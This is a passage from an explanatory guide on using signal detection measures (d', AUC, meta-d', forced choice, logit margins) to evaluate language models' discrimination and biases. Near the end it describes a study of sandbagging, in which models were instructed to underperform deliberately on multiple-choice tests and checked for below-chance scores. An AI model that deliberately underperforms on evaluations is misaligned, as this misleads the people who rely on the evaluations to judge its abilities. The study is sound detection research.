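Collecting the points of an ROC curve with different prompts takes a new run for each point, and a new wording may change the sensitivity as well as the criterion. Confidence ratings provide several points from a single run. The tester asks the model to rate each text, for example from 1 for "surely consistent" to 4 for "surely contradictory", and then chooses which ratings to count as "yes". Here is an invented result for 100 texts of each kind:

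| Rating | Contradictory texts | Consistent texts | H if this rating or higher counts as "yes" | F on the same rule | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 26 | 50 | 1 | 1 | None |

A four-point rating scale gives three useful points on the ROC curve, because counting every rating as "yes" always produces hit and false-alarm rates of 1. If the model gives a "yes" or "no" and a separate confidence rating from 1 to 5, Kornbrot's method combines them into one scale that runs from a very confident "no", through an unsure "no" and an unsure "yes", to a very confident "yes".

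In the table, d' falls by almost half as the criterion becomes laxer, although the ratings are the same throughout, because the two curves have different widths. If they were equally wide, plotting z(H) against z(F) would give a straight line with a slope of 1. Here the points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.71. The slope equals the standard deviation for the consistent texts divided by the one for the contradictory texts, so the evidence for the contradictory texts is about 1.4 times as spread out. The formula for d' is correct only when the slope is 1, but the psychologist John Swets pointed out that slopes vary in real data.

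The measure d_a allows for unequal widths by dividing the distance between the two centres by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. If the line through the points has slope s and crosses z(F) = 0 at height a, then d_a = a × √(2/(1 + s²)). In the example, a is 0.65 and d_a is 0.75. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d'.

A tester can also measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen contradictory text has a higher rating than a randomly chosen consistent one. Chance is 0.5. Comparing all 10,000 pairs of texts in the example, and counting each tie as half, gives an AUC of 0.69. This method doesn't assume bell curves, but it tends to underestimate the area because a coarse scale produces many ties. Fitting a smooth curve gives 0.70. For a fitted curve, AUC and d_a can each be calculated from the other, since d_a = √2 × z(AUC).

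Both measures assume that a higher rating reflects more evidence. A language model's rating is also text it generates, and models tend to use few values. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78% of the confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of three round numbers. A model that used only three values would provide two points on the curve, however many values the scale allowed.

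Even so, ratings can show discrimination that the labels hide. The highest hit rate for machine-written messages in Laubrock's pilot study, 0.16, is compatible with almost any sensitivity. Combined with a false-alarm rate of 0.02, it would give a d' of 1.06, and with one of 0.16 it would give zero. The table below gives the AUC of the models' confidence ratings and converts it into d_a, on the assumption that the evidence forms bell curves:

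| Model | AUC over five wordings of the prompt | Equivalent d_a |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 | −1.2 to −0.6 |

A negative d_a means the model tended to order the messages backwards. In a separate experiment, people reached an AUC of 0.82 on these messages, within the range for Claude Opus 4.6.

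Accuracy would be a poor measure here because 239 of the 300 messages in Laubrock's collection are machine-written. A model that ignored the messages would be right 80% of the time if it always answered "AI" and 20% if it always answered "human". The AUC does not depend on this proportion, but it varied by 0.21 across prompts for Claude Opus 4.6. Moving the criterion along a fixed curve cannot change the area under it, so the prompt's wording must have changed either the evidence or how finely the model graded it.

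### Whether confidence tracks the model's own errors

So far, we have used the ratings to measure how well a model can separate two kinds of text. They can also measure a different ability, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose a model finds 80% of contradictions, wrongly reports one in 20% of consistent texts, and gives a confidence of 4 out of 5 every time. Its d' is 1.68, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

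Metacognitive sensitivity can be good even when the confidence percentages are unrealistic. Servajean and Servajean describe someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, although the person is far too sure of the wrong ones. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

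The simplest measure of metacognitive sensitivity is another AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Researchers call this AUC2, and Cacioli's temperature study used an AUC of this kind. But AUC2 also depends on how hard the task is for the model. When the evidence separates the two kinds of text well, right answers tend to have strong evidence behind them and wrong ones weak evidence, so a model can get a higher AUC2 without making better use of its evidence.

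Meta-d' compares the model with an ideal observer, whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from the criterion. It is the d' that this observer would need to reproduce the model's pattern of confidence on right and wrong answers, with c/d' held at its value from the main task. The ratio of meta-d' to d', called the M-ratio, measures how much of the available evidence reaches the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from the answers, and a higher ratio means that confidence contains information not reflected in the answers.

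A model with a d' of 2 and no bias is right 84% of the time. If an ideal observer with the same d' reported high confidence whenever the evidence was more than one standard deviation from the criterion, it would do so on 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. If the model instead reports high confidence on 59% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones, an ideal observer with a d' of 1 could produce the same two figures. The model's meta-d' is therefore 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5.

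Servajean and Servajean applied this measure to their three models on three tasks. The first task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, the second whether it came from speech or writing, and the third whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

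| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
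| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so the models' confidence ratings never captured all the sensitivity shown in their answers. In the first task the three models were equally sensitive, but DeepSeek's confidence was clearly less informative than the others'. AUC2 can mislead when compared across tasks. DeepSeek's AUC2 fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, while its M-ratio hardly changed. The two measures can also rank results differently, as DeepSeek had a higher AUC2 on the first task than Mistral had on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

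Some of the low AUC2 values may come from the rating scale. On the third task, Mistral used essentially two of the five levels, and a coarse scale reduces the area under the curve. The comparison between models is also uneven, because GPT-5 reasoned before it answered and DeepSeek did not. The M-ratio may not fully correct for task difficulty. Servajean and Servajean cite researchers who have recently questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of d' and of a general tendency to give high or low confidence.

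Cacioli applied the same measure to open questions, using the model's token probabilities as its confidence. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. For each answer, Cacioli averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, so that a higher average counted as greater confidence. At a temperature of 1, the 5,000 trivia questions gave these results:

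| Model | Accuracy | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

AUC2 and M-ratio rank the models very differently. Gemma has the lowest AUC2 but shares the highest M-ratio. Mistral has the highest AUC2 but the lowest M-ratio, and Cacioli concludes that it has the best discrimination but the worst self-monitoring. It is the only model whose M-ratio is reliably below 1 (uncertainty interval 0.77 to 0.94).

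That conclusion depends on an unusual meaning of d'. Open questions do not come in two kinds, so they produce no hits or false alarms in the ordinary sense. Cacioli's d' measures how well the average log-probability separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is already a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness. The meta-d' comes from the same averages, sorted into eight bins. If the averages for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, the M-ratio would be 1 apart from sampling error, however well or badly the model monitored itself. A lower ratio can therefore arise from the shape of the curves alone. Mistral's curves had the most unequal widths of the models, and allowing for this raised its sensitivity from a d' of 1.60 to a d_a of 1.97. Its low M-ratio may show only that bell curves of equal width fit its data poorly. Servajean and Servajean avoid this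 problem by calculating d' from the answers to two-choice questions and meta-d' from separate ratings.

Cacioli also argues that the M-ratio is a better guide than AUC2 when a system should answer only the questions it is confident about. Among the more confident half of each model's answers, 77.4% of Gemma's were correct and 70.7% of Mistral's, although Mistral had the higher AUC2. But Gemma was also more accurate before any answers were discarded. Discarding the less confident half raised Gemma's accuracy by 17 percentage points and Mistral's by 28, so on this test Mistral's confidence was more useful for choosing which answers to keep.

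## Forced-choice tests and the biases that survive them

In a yes/no test, each answer depends on how much evidence the model requires before it answers "yes". A forced-choice test removes that requirement because the tester shows the model two texts, exactly one of which contradicts itself, and asks which one it is. A readiness to report contradictions doesn't affect the answer, since the model must pick one text and reject the other. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that an observer comparing two stimuli can always choose the one that produces the stronger response, so the observer needs no fixed criterion.

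### From the share correct to sensitivity

Suppose again that the evidence forms two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres d' apart. The share of correct choices, P, then follows from d':

1. The model picks the text with more evidence. It is right whenever the evidence for the contradictory text minus the evidence for the consistent one is above zero.
2. On average, that difference is d'. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2.
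3. P is the share of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation that lies above zero, which gives z(P) = d'/√2.
4. Rearranging gives d' = √2 × z(P).

The two models in the earlier example both had a d' of 1.03, so d'/√2 is 0.73, which corresponds to 77% correct on a forced-choice test. Even without bias, they would have answered only 70% of the yes/no questions correctly. Forced choice is easier because the second text provides evidence too.

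P also equals the AUC, whatever the shape of the curves, if the tester draws the two texts at random. This is because a model that picks the higher-scoring text is right exactly as often as the contradictory text scores above the consistent one. In Laubrock's pilot study, the ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it should pick the machine-written message out of a random pair 69% to 90% of the time, provided that seeing two messages at once doesn't change its evidence.

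A question with two possible answers is a two-alternative test in this sense only if it presents two items to compare. In the colour experiment on inattentional blindness, people saw only one line and said whether it was red or blue. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* therefore calculates d' as in a yes/no test and gets 0.38. Dividing by √2, as for a comparison of two items, would have given 0.27.

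With m texts, the model is right if the contradictory one has more evidence than all the others. Its expected accuracy is

P = ∫ φ(x − d') × Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

where φ is the height of a standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The first factor is the likelihood that the contradictory text has evidence x, and the second is the probability that all m − 1 consistent texts have less. A d' of 1.03 gives 77% correct with two options, 56% with four and 35% with ten, where chance is 50%, 25% and 10%. To work back from accuracy to d', the tester tries different values until the formula gives the observed accuracy. Cacioli used this conversion in the temperature study for 2,000 trivia questions with four options. The three wrong options resembled the right one in subject, length and meaning, because an option that is obviously wrong adds almost no difficulty and the formula assumes that all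 the wrong ones are equally tempting.

### When the model reads both texts together

The factor √2 assumes that the model assesses each text separately and that the two assessments vary independently. But a language model reads both texts in one prompt, so its hidden states for the second text can reflect a comparison with the first, while those for the first cannot reflect the second. The order of the texts therefore affects the computation even if the model has no preference for either position.

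Matching the texts also breaks the assumption. If both texts in a pair come from the bakery scenario, anything about bakeries that makes a text look contradictory affects both and cancels out in the comparison. If the two amounts of evidence have a correlation of r, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)) instead of √2. When r is 0.5, a d' of 1.03 gives 85% correct. The usual conversion would turn that 85% into a d' of 1.46, although the model's evidence about single texts is the same as before. The proportion correct also no longer equals the AUC, because the AUC compares every contradictory text with every consistent one, not just with its own partner.

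Seeing both texts together can also give the model information that neither text provides alone. If they differ only in "Monday" and "Friday", the model can find the decisive word by looking for the difference. A forced-choice score therefore measures how well the model compares texts, which may be better or worse than how well it judges a single text. To find out how much seeing both texts matters, the tester can have the model rate each text for contradiction in a separate conversation, then calculate how often the contradictory text in a pair gets the higher rating. Tests that compare the probabilities of two sentences similarly avoid showing the model both at once.

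### Preferences for a position

Forced choice removes the bias towards "yes" but can introduce a bias towards the first or second item. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that studies have found several types of bias in people's comparisons, although the standard theory assumes that people favour neither item. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, a forced-choice test is criterion-free only if an observer with no information would choose each position equally often. Otherwise, accuracy is too high when the target is in the favoured position.

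Suppose a model with a d' of 1.03 favours the second text, choosing the first only if the evidence for it exceeds that for the second by at least one standard deviation of the difference. It is right 39.3% of the time when the contradictory text comes first and 95.8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 67.6%, which the simple conversion turns into a d' of 0.64. The bias lowers the estimate even though the test uses both orders equally.

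The tester can correct for this position bias by treating "first" like "yes" in a yes/no test. Let H be the share of "first" answers when the contradictory text comes first, and F the share when it comes second. Then d' = (z(H) − z(F))/√2. Here H is 0.393 and F is 0.042, which gives the true value of 1.03. If the model always chooses the second text, H and F are both zero and its sensitivity can't be determined, as with a model that always answers "yes".

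Language models often favor a response because of its position when developers use them as judges to pick the better of two. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one data set, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7% in another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare responses that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped, and the rate for the most stable model was 24.4%.

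Models differ in which position they favor. *BayesJudge* (2026) collected the pairs of summaries for which a model's verdict changed with their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. A measure of net preference would miss much of DeepSeek's inconsistency, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses such a measure, the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first response wins. The values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper predicted values below 0.05 for three models that reason before they answer, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro had one.

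A position preference matters most when the two items are hard to tell apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models choose the easier of two reading texts and found that most of the inconsistent choices involved pairs of similar difficulty. A fixed preference would produce this pattern because it can outweigh a small difference in the evidence but not a large one. The study also found that a model's overall position bias poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts.

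Researchers can also estimate the preference for one position and remove it from the result. *DIAL* (2026) describes statistical models of paired comparisons that include display order. In the simplest version, the log-odds of choosing the first item equal its strength minus the second item's strength, plus a constant for the order. Showing pairs in both orders lets researchers separate the constant from the strengths.

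### Splitting one "yes" into its parts

Many properties don't suit a comparison of two texts, so testers still need yes/no questions. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures which parts of such an answer come from the wording, the layout and the verdict itself. Ten models in 23 configurations answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following it. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. The questions have no correct answers, so the study measures bias but not sensitivity.

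The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that differ in a single word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the rule-breaking course, and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₁ be the probability of "yes" to the first question and p₂ the probability of "no" to the second. Both answers favour breaking the rule. A model that really favours it will have a high p₁ and a high p₂, while a lean towards "yes" raises p₁ and lowers p₂. Huang therefore calculates two numbers:

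- stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1
- pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Both run from −1 to +1. Some invented cases show how they work:

| Behaviour | p₁ | p₂ | Stance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the course and has no lean | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Favours the course and leans towards "yes" | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

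If the prompt ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", a bias towards "yes" could also be a bias towards the option printed first. Huang therefore repeated the questions with "no" printed first. Averaging the bias towards "yes" across the two versions gives the effect of the word, because the effect of position reverses with the order and cancels out. Half the difference between the two versions gives the effect of position.

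For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, so the model answered "no" to almost everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Its preference for the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of this, and its preference for the option printed last accounts for −0.21. When "no" was printed first, the two preferences favored opposite answers, and the pull shrank to −0.49.

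The word "yes" is still both a particular token and an expression of agreement with the question. To separate these roles, Huang replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order in which the answers were printed, producing eight versions of each question. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for any preference for the affirmative answer that remains regardless of its letter or position in the prompt.

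| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards "yes" when it comes first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 is the most biased model in the study by the usual check, which compares only the approve and oppose versions, and GPT-5.6-Luna is among the least biased. But when the models answer with letters, Luna has the largest verdict attachment (uncertainty interval 0.27 to 0.58), and Sonnet 4.5's is indistinguishable from zero. Luna's attachment also appeared when it answered with digits and with plus and minus signs.

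Huang concludes that the yes/no test conceals Luna's attachment to affirmative verdicts, but the yes/no answers cannot establish this. The word effect and the verdict attachment are both calculated as the model's average preference for the affirmative answer, and only the labels differ. Luna may therefore favor the word "no" about as strongly as it favors affirmative verdicts, so that the two preferences cancel. Or the attachment may arise only when a symbol stands in for the word.

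The size of the attachment also depends on how the tester reverses the question. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is no longer clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85, but its figures are less complete because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no versions had a readable answer in every version.

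A small pull can mean that the questions were too easy. Huang models the probability of each answer as a curve that depends on (θ + m)/s for one member of a flip pair and (θ − m)/s for the other, where θ is the model's stance on a numerical scale, m is the strength of the bias and s is how gradually the answer changes. With an m of 0.1 and an s of 0.2, a model that is undecided (θ = 0) has probabilities of 62% and 38%, a pull of 0.24. At a θ of 0.8 the probabilities are 99% and 97%, and the pull almost disappears. The words had little pull on GPT-5.4-mini even though it was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence that they had little influence on it. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its small pull is much weaker evidence. A tester should likewise include texts that the model finds hard, because a bias is difficult to detect on easy ones.

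### When averaging makes a bias look like neutrality

Showing every item in both orders stops a position preference from favouring one option, but it can also hide the preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested nine models on 18 workplace and personal dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the options swapped in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose B all 40 times. Because each option was labelled B in half of the trials, the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time, the same average as for a model with no preference between the options.

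Researchers often summarize forced-choice results by how far the average choice is from 50%, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete consistency. A low score can mean that the model has no firm opinion or, as Won and colleagues show, that it always picks the same letter. They call a dilemma position-locked if the model favors the same letter in both orders of the options, and recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas with every score.

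The share of locked dilemmas should be compared with the share that random answers would produce. If a model answers at random 20 times in each order, A gets the majority with probability 0.412, B gets it with the same probability, and otherwise they tie. The same letter therefore wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so about 6 of 18 dilemmas would look locked by chance.

Three models had low consistency scores in the first round of tests, and all three had high lock rates. Won and colleagues then tested them again through other connections:

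| Model | Measure | As first tested | Direct connection, no reasoning | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Consistency | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Consistency | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Consistency | 0.06 | None | 0.63 |
| | Locked | 100% | None | 22% |

The first tests used a subscription command-line tool for the Claude models and a third-party program with a small token budget for DeepSeek. DeepSeek returns nothing without a reasoning budget, so it has no middle result. DeepSeek's lock rate of 100% is far above chance. Opus's 61% is also unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.017), but Sonnet's 50% could be.

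Most of the rise in consistency came from changing the connection, not from enabling reasoning. Models don't always reason when reasoning is enabled, and Opus did so on only 18% of its answers even at the highest setting. Won and colleagues don't treat the last column as the models' true opinions. The results show only that the low scores in the first column are not evidence of neutrality.

The same problem arises when the questions have correct answers. If a model answers each pair once in each order, its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which it is locked, meaning that it chooses the same position both times. An accuracy of 60% could come from a model that is locked on 80% of pairs and right on the rest, or from one that is never locked and gets 40% of pairs wrong in both orders. The first model errs mainly because of its position preference,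 while the second responds to the content of the texts but often misjudges it.

Refusals can distort the lock rate too. Opus declined to choose on 74 of 720 trials through the direct connection, often on the grounds that a single letter would be misleading, but it never declined through the command-line tool. Adding a system prompt typical of AI agents, a standing instruction placed before the question, also eliminated the refusals. Won and colleagues first used a program that searched the whole reply for an A or a B. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged 26 times on one dilemma, and the program took letters from those replies, which made the dilemma look locked. Accepting only replies that begin with A or B removed this false result.

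### Scores below chance

If a two-option test puts the correct answer first half of the time, a model with no information will get about half of the questions right, whatever its preferences. A score well below 50% therefore requires information about the correct answers. For example, a model that guesses on 100 questions has only about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right. The formula gives a d' of −0.54 for 35% correct, which is as far from zero as the d' for 65%.

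Psychologists use below-chance scores on forced-choice tests to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Cacioli explains that these scores are rare even among people who feign impairment, so a score at or above chance does not rule out deliberate failure.

A score below chance doesn't prove deliberate failure either. As Laubrock points out, it shows that the evidence behind the answers favours wrong options over right ones, and a misapplied cue can cause that. In one of Laubrock's experiments, training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved a model's recognition of machine-written newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. An unbalanced answer key can also produce a low score when the model has no information about the answers. If the correct option comes first on only 30 of 100 questions, a model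 that always picks the first option scores 30%.

Cacioli tested whether below-chance scores could reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered ten-option questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered 500 questions per subject under each of four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One instruction was to underperform deliberately, as if the model were much weaker.

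When the models were told to do badly, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the chance level of 10%. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as they had without the instruction on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama's answers changed much more, but they moved towards particular positions instead of away from the correct answers. It chose E on 31.8% of questions and F on 26.1%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction to do badly raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

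When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. Both models could therefore use their information to avoid correct answers, but the general instruction to underperform had not led them to do so. Llama did not fall below chance under any instruction. Cacioli suggests checking for a change in how often a model chooses each answer position, which would have exposed Llama's behaviour. This check requires a baseline of honest answers, and the result may not hold for larger models. The study also presented the options in only one order, so it could not directly test whether Llama would keep choosing E if they were reordered.

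### A procedure for the bakery set

Each of the 60 scenarios contains four pairs of texts that share a first sentence and differ only in the day on which Ana buys something. One text in each pair is contradictory and the other is consistent, which gives 240 pairs. The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Ask two questions about each pair in separate conversations: which text contradicts itself, and which is consistent. A model that picks the more striking text regardless of the question will be right on one and wrong on the other.
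2. Print each pair in both orders. Label the texts with neutral symbols and swap the labels independently of the order, so that a preference for a symbol can be told apart from a preference for a position. Even letters are not entirely neutral, since Huang's estimates for Sonnet 4.5 show a pull of 0.40 towards "B", based on 11 dilemmas. With two questions, two orders and two labellings, the 240 pairs need 1,920 trials.
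3. Accept only replies that begin with one of the labels. Count refusals and unclear replies separately for each version, and calculate the results once without them and once with them marked wrong.
4. Report how often the model chooses the same position in both orders, beside the share expected from guessing. That share is 50% with one answer per order and 34% with a majority vote over 20. Do the same for the labels.
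5. Calculate d' from H and F, resampling whole scenarios for the uncertainty interval. Because the pairs are matched, compare the result only with other tests that use matched pairs.

If the model chooses the same position for nearly every pair, the tester should record its sensitivity as unknown and examine the scores behind its choices.

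## Reading the probabilities of the answers

A tester who can read the logits can use the margin between "yes" and "no" instead of confidence ratings. The tester gives the model each text with a yes/no question, records the margin where the answer begins, ranks the texts by margin and computes the AUC. This calculation involves no criterion, because nobody has to decide how large a margin counts as "yes".

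### Ten texts and ten times "yes"

Here are invented margins for five contradictory and five consistent texts, with the probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" were the only candidates:

| Text | Margin | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 6.1 | 99.8% |
| Contradictory | 5.4 | 99.6% |
| Contradictory | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| Contradictory | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| Consistent | 3.4 | 96.8% |
| Contradictory | 3.0 | 95.3% |
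| Consistent | 2.6 | 93.1% |
| Consistent | 1.9 | 87.0% |
| Consistent | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| Consistent | 0.5 | 62.2% |

Every margin is positive, so a program that picks the token with the highest logit prints "yes" ten times. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both 1, and the corrected d' is 0. But if each of the five contradictory texts is paired with each of the other five, the contradictory text has the larger margin in 24 of the 25 pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.96, equivalent to a d_a of about 2.5.

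To turn the margins back into answers, the tester needs a cut-off other than zero. A cut-off of either 2.8 or 3.8 sorts nine of the ten texts correctly. The cut-off's distance from zero measures the model's lean, in logits. The tester should choose the cut-off on one half of the scenarios and compute the hit and false-alarm rates on the other half, because choosing and testing on the same texts overstates how well the model discriminates. Even if the margins carried no information, the best cut-off would be right 65% of the time on average with five texts of each kind, and 53% with 240 of each kind.

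### The probability of an answer and the probability of a sentence

Researchers can also use probabilities to measure discrimination without asking the model a question. The log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole sentence. Linguists use this to test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They count the model as correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

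The margin between "yes" and "no" depends on the model's understanding of the question, while the probability of a sentence depends on everything that makes the sentence likely, including its topic, its length and how common its words are. For the bakery texts, a tester could leave out the question and compare the probabilities of "Monday" and "Friday" as the day Ana buys bread. One day may be more common than the other, so the tester would measure how much the gap between their log-probabilities changes when "open" is replaced with "closed".

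Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. In one task, they read the probabilities of possible next words and also asked the model which word was most likely to come next. In others, they compared the probabilities of two sentences and also asked the model about those sentences, either one at a time or side by side. The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The further a question was from next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurements.

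Response bias could explain part of that gap. When Hu and Levy asked about single sentences, they counted an answer as correct only if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for a good sentence and less probable for a bad one, which puts the cut-off where the two are equally probable. The direct method compared two sentences, so it needed no cut-off. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain the results on the side-by-side questions, where the models improved but still mostly did worse than on the direct measurement.

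Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested which models' performance drops most when they are questioned. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because the instructions are hard to follow. In 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they compared asking questions with reading probabilities directly, and free answers with a choice among fixed options. Questions and free answers were the harder formats. The gap between the harder and easier formats tended to shrink as models grew, and did so reliably for three of the four abilities tested. In one model tested throughout its training, the easier format also revealed abilities earlier. Failure to answer correctly is therefore weaker evidence of inability in a small model than in a large one.

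### A dispute about grammar

The choice of method mattered most in an argument over whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Half of the sentences were grammatical. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time and were right 57.2% of the time. Since the two kinds of sentence were equally common, each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers determine its hit and false-alarm rates, and so its sensitivity and criterion:

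| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

Davinci3 has the highest sensitivity of the three models but the lowest accuracy, because its strong bias towards "yes" makes it get more answers wrong. Bias doesn't explain all the models' errors, since all three also have low sensitivity. Even an unbiased observer with a d' of 0.64 would be right only 63% of the time.

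Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80 and compared the probabilities within each pair. The two davinci models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), on which people are also below chance. They also gave four models the prompt shown to the human participants, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if not. With this prompt, all the models except davinci2 lost their bias towards accepting sentences. The davinci models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

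The critics found this comparison unfair because people can judge one sentence at a time (*Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly with davinci2 and 58% with davinci3. Across 13 other models and two data sets, the figure ranged from 55% to 61%. These results are weaker than they look because the cut-off was chosen to fit the same sentences it was tested on. With 80 unrelated sentences of each kind, random scores would reach about 55% this way.

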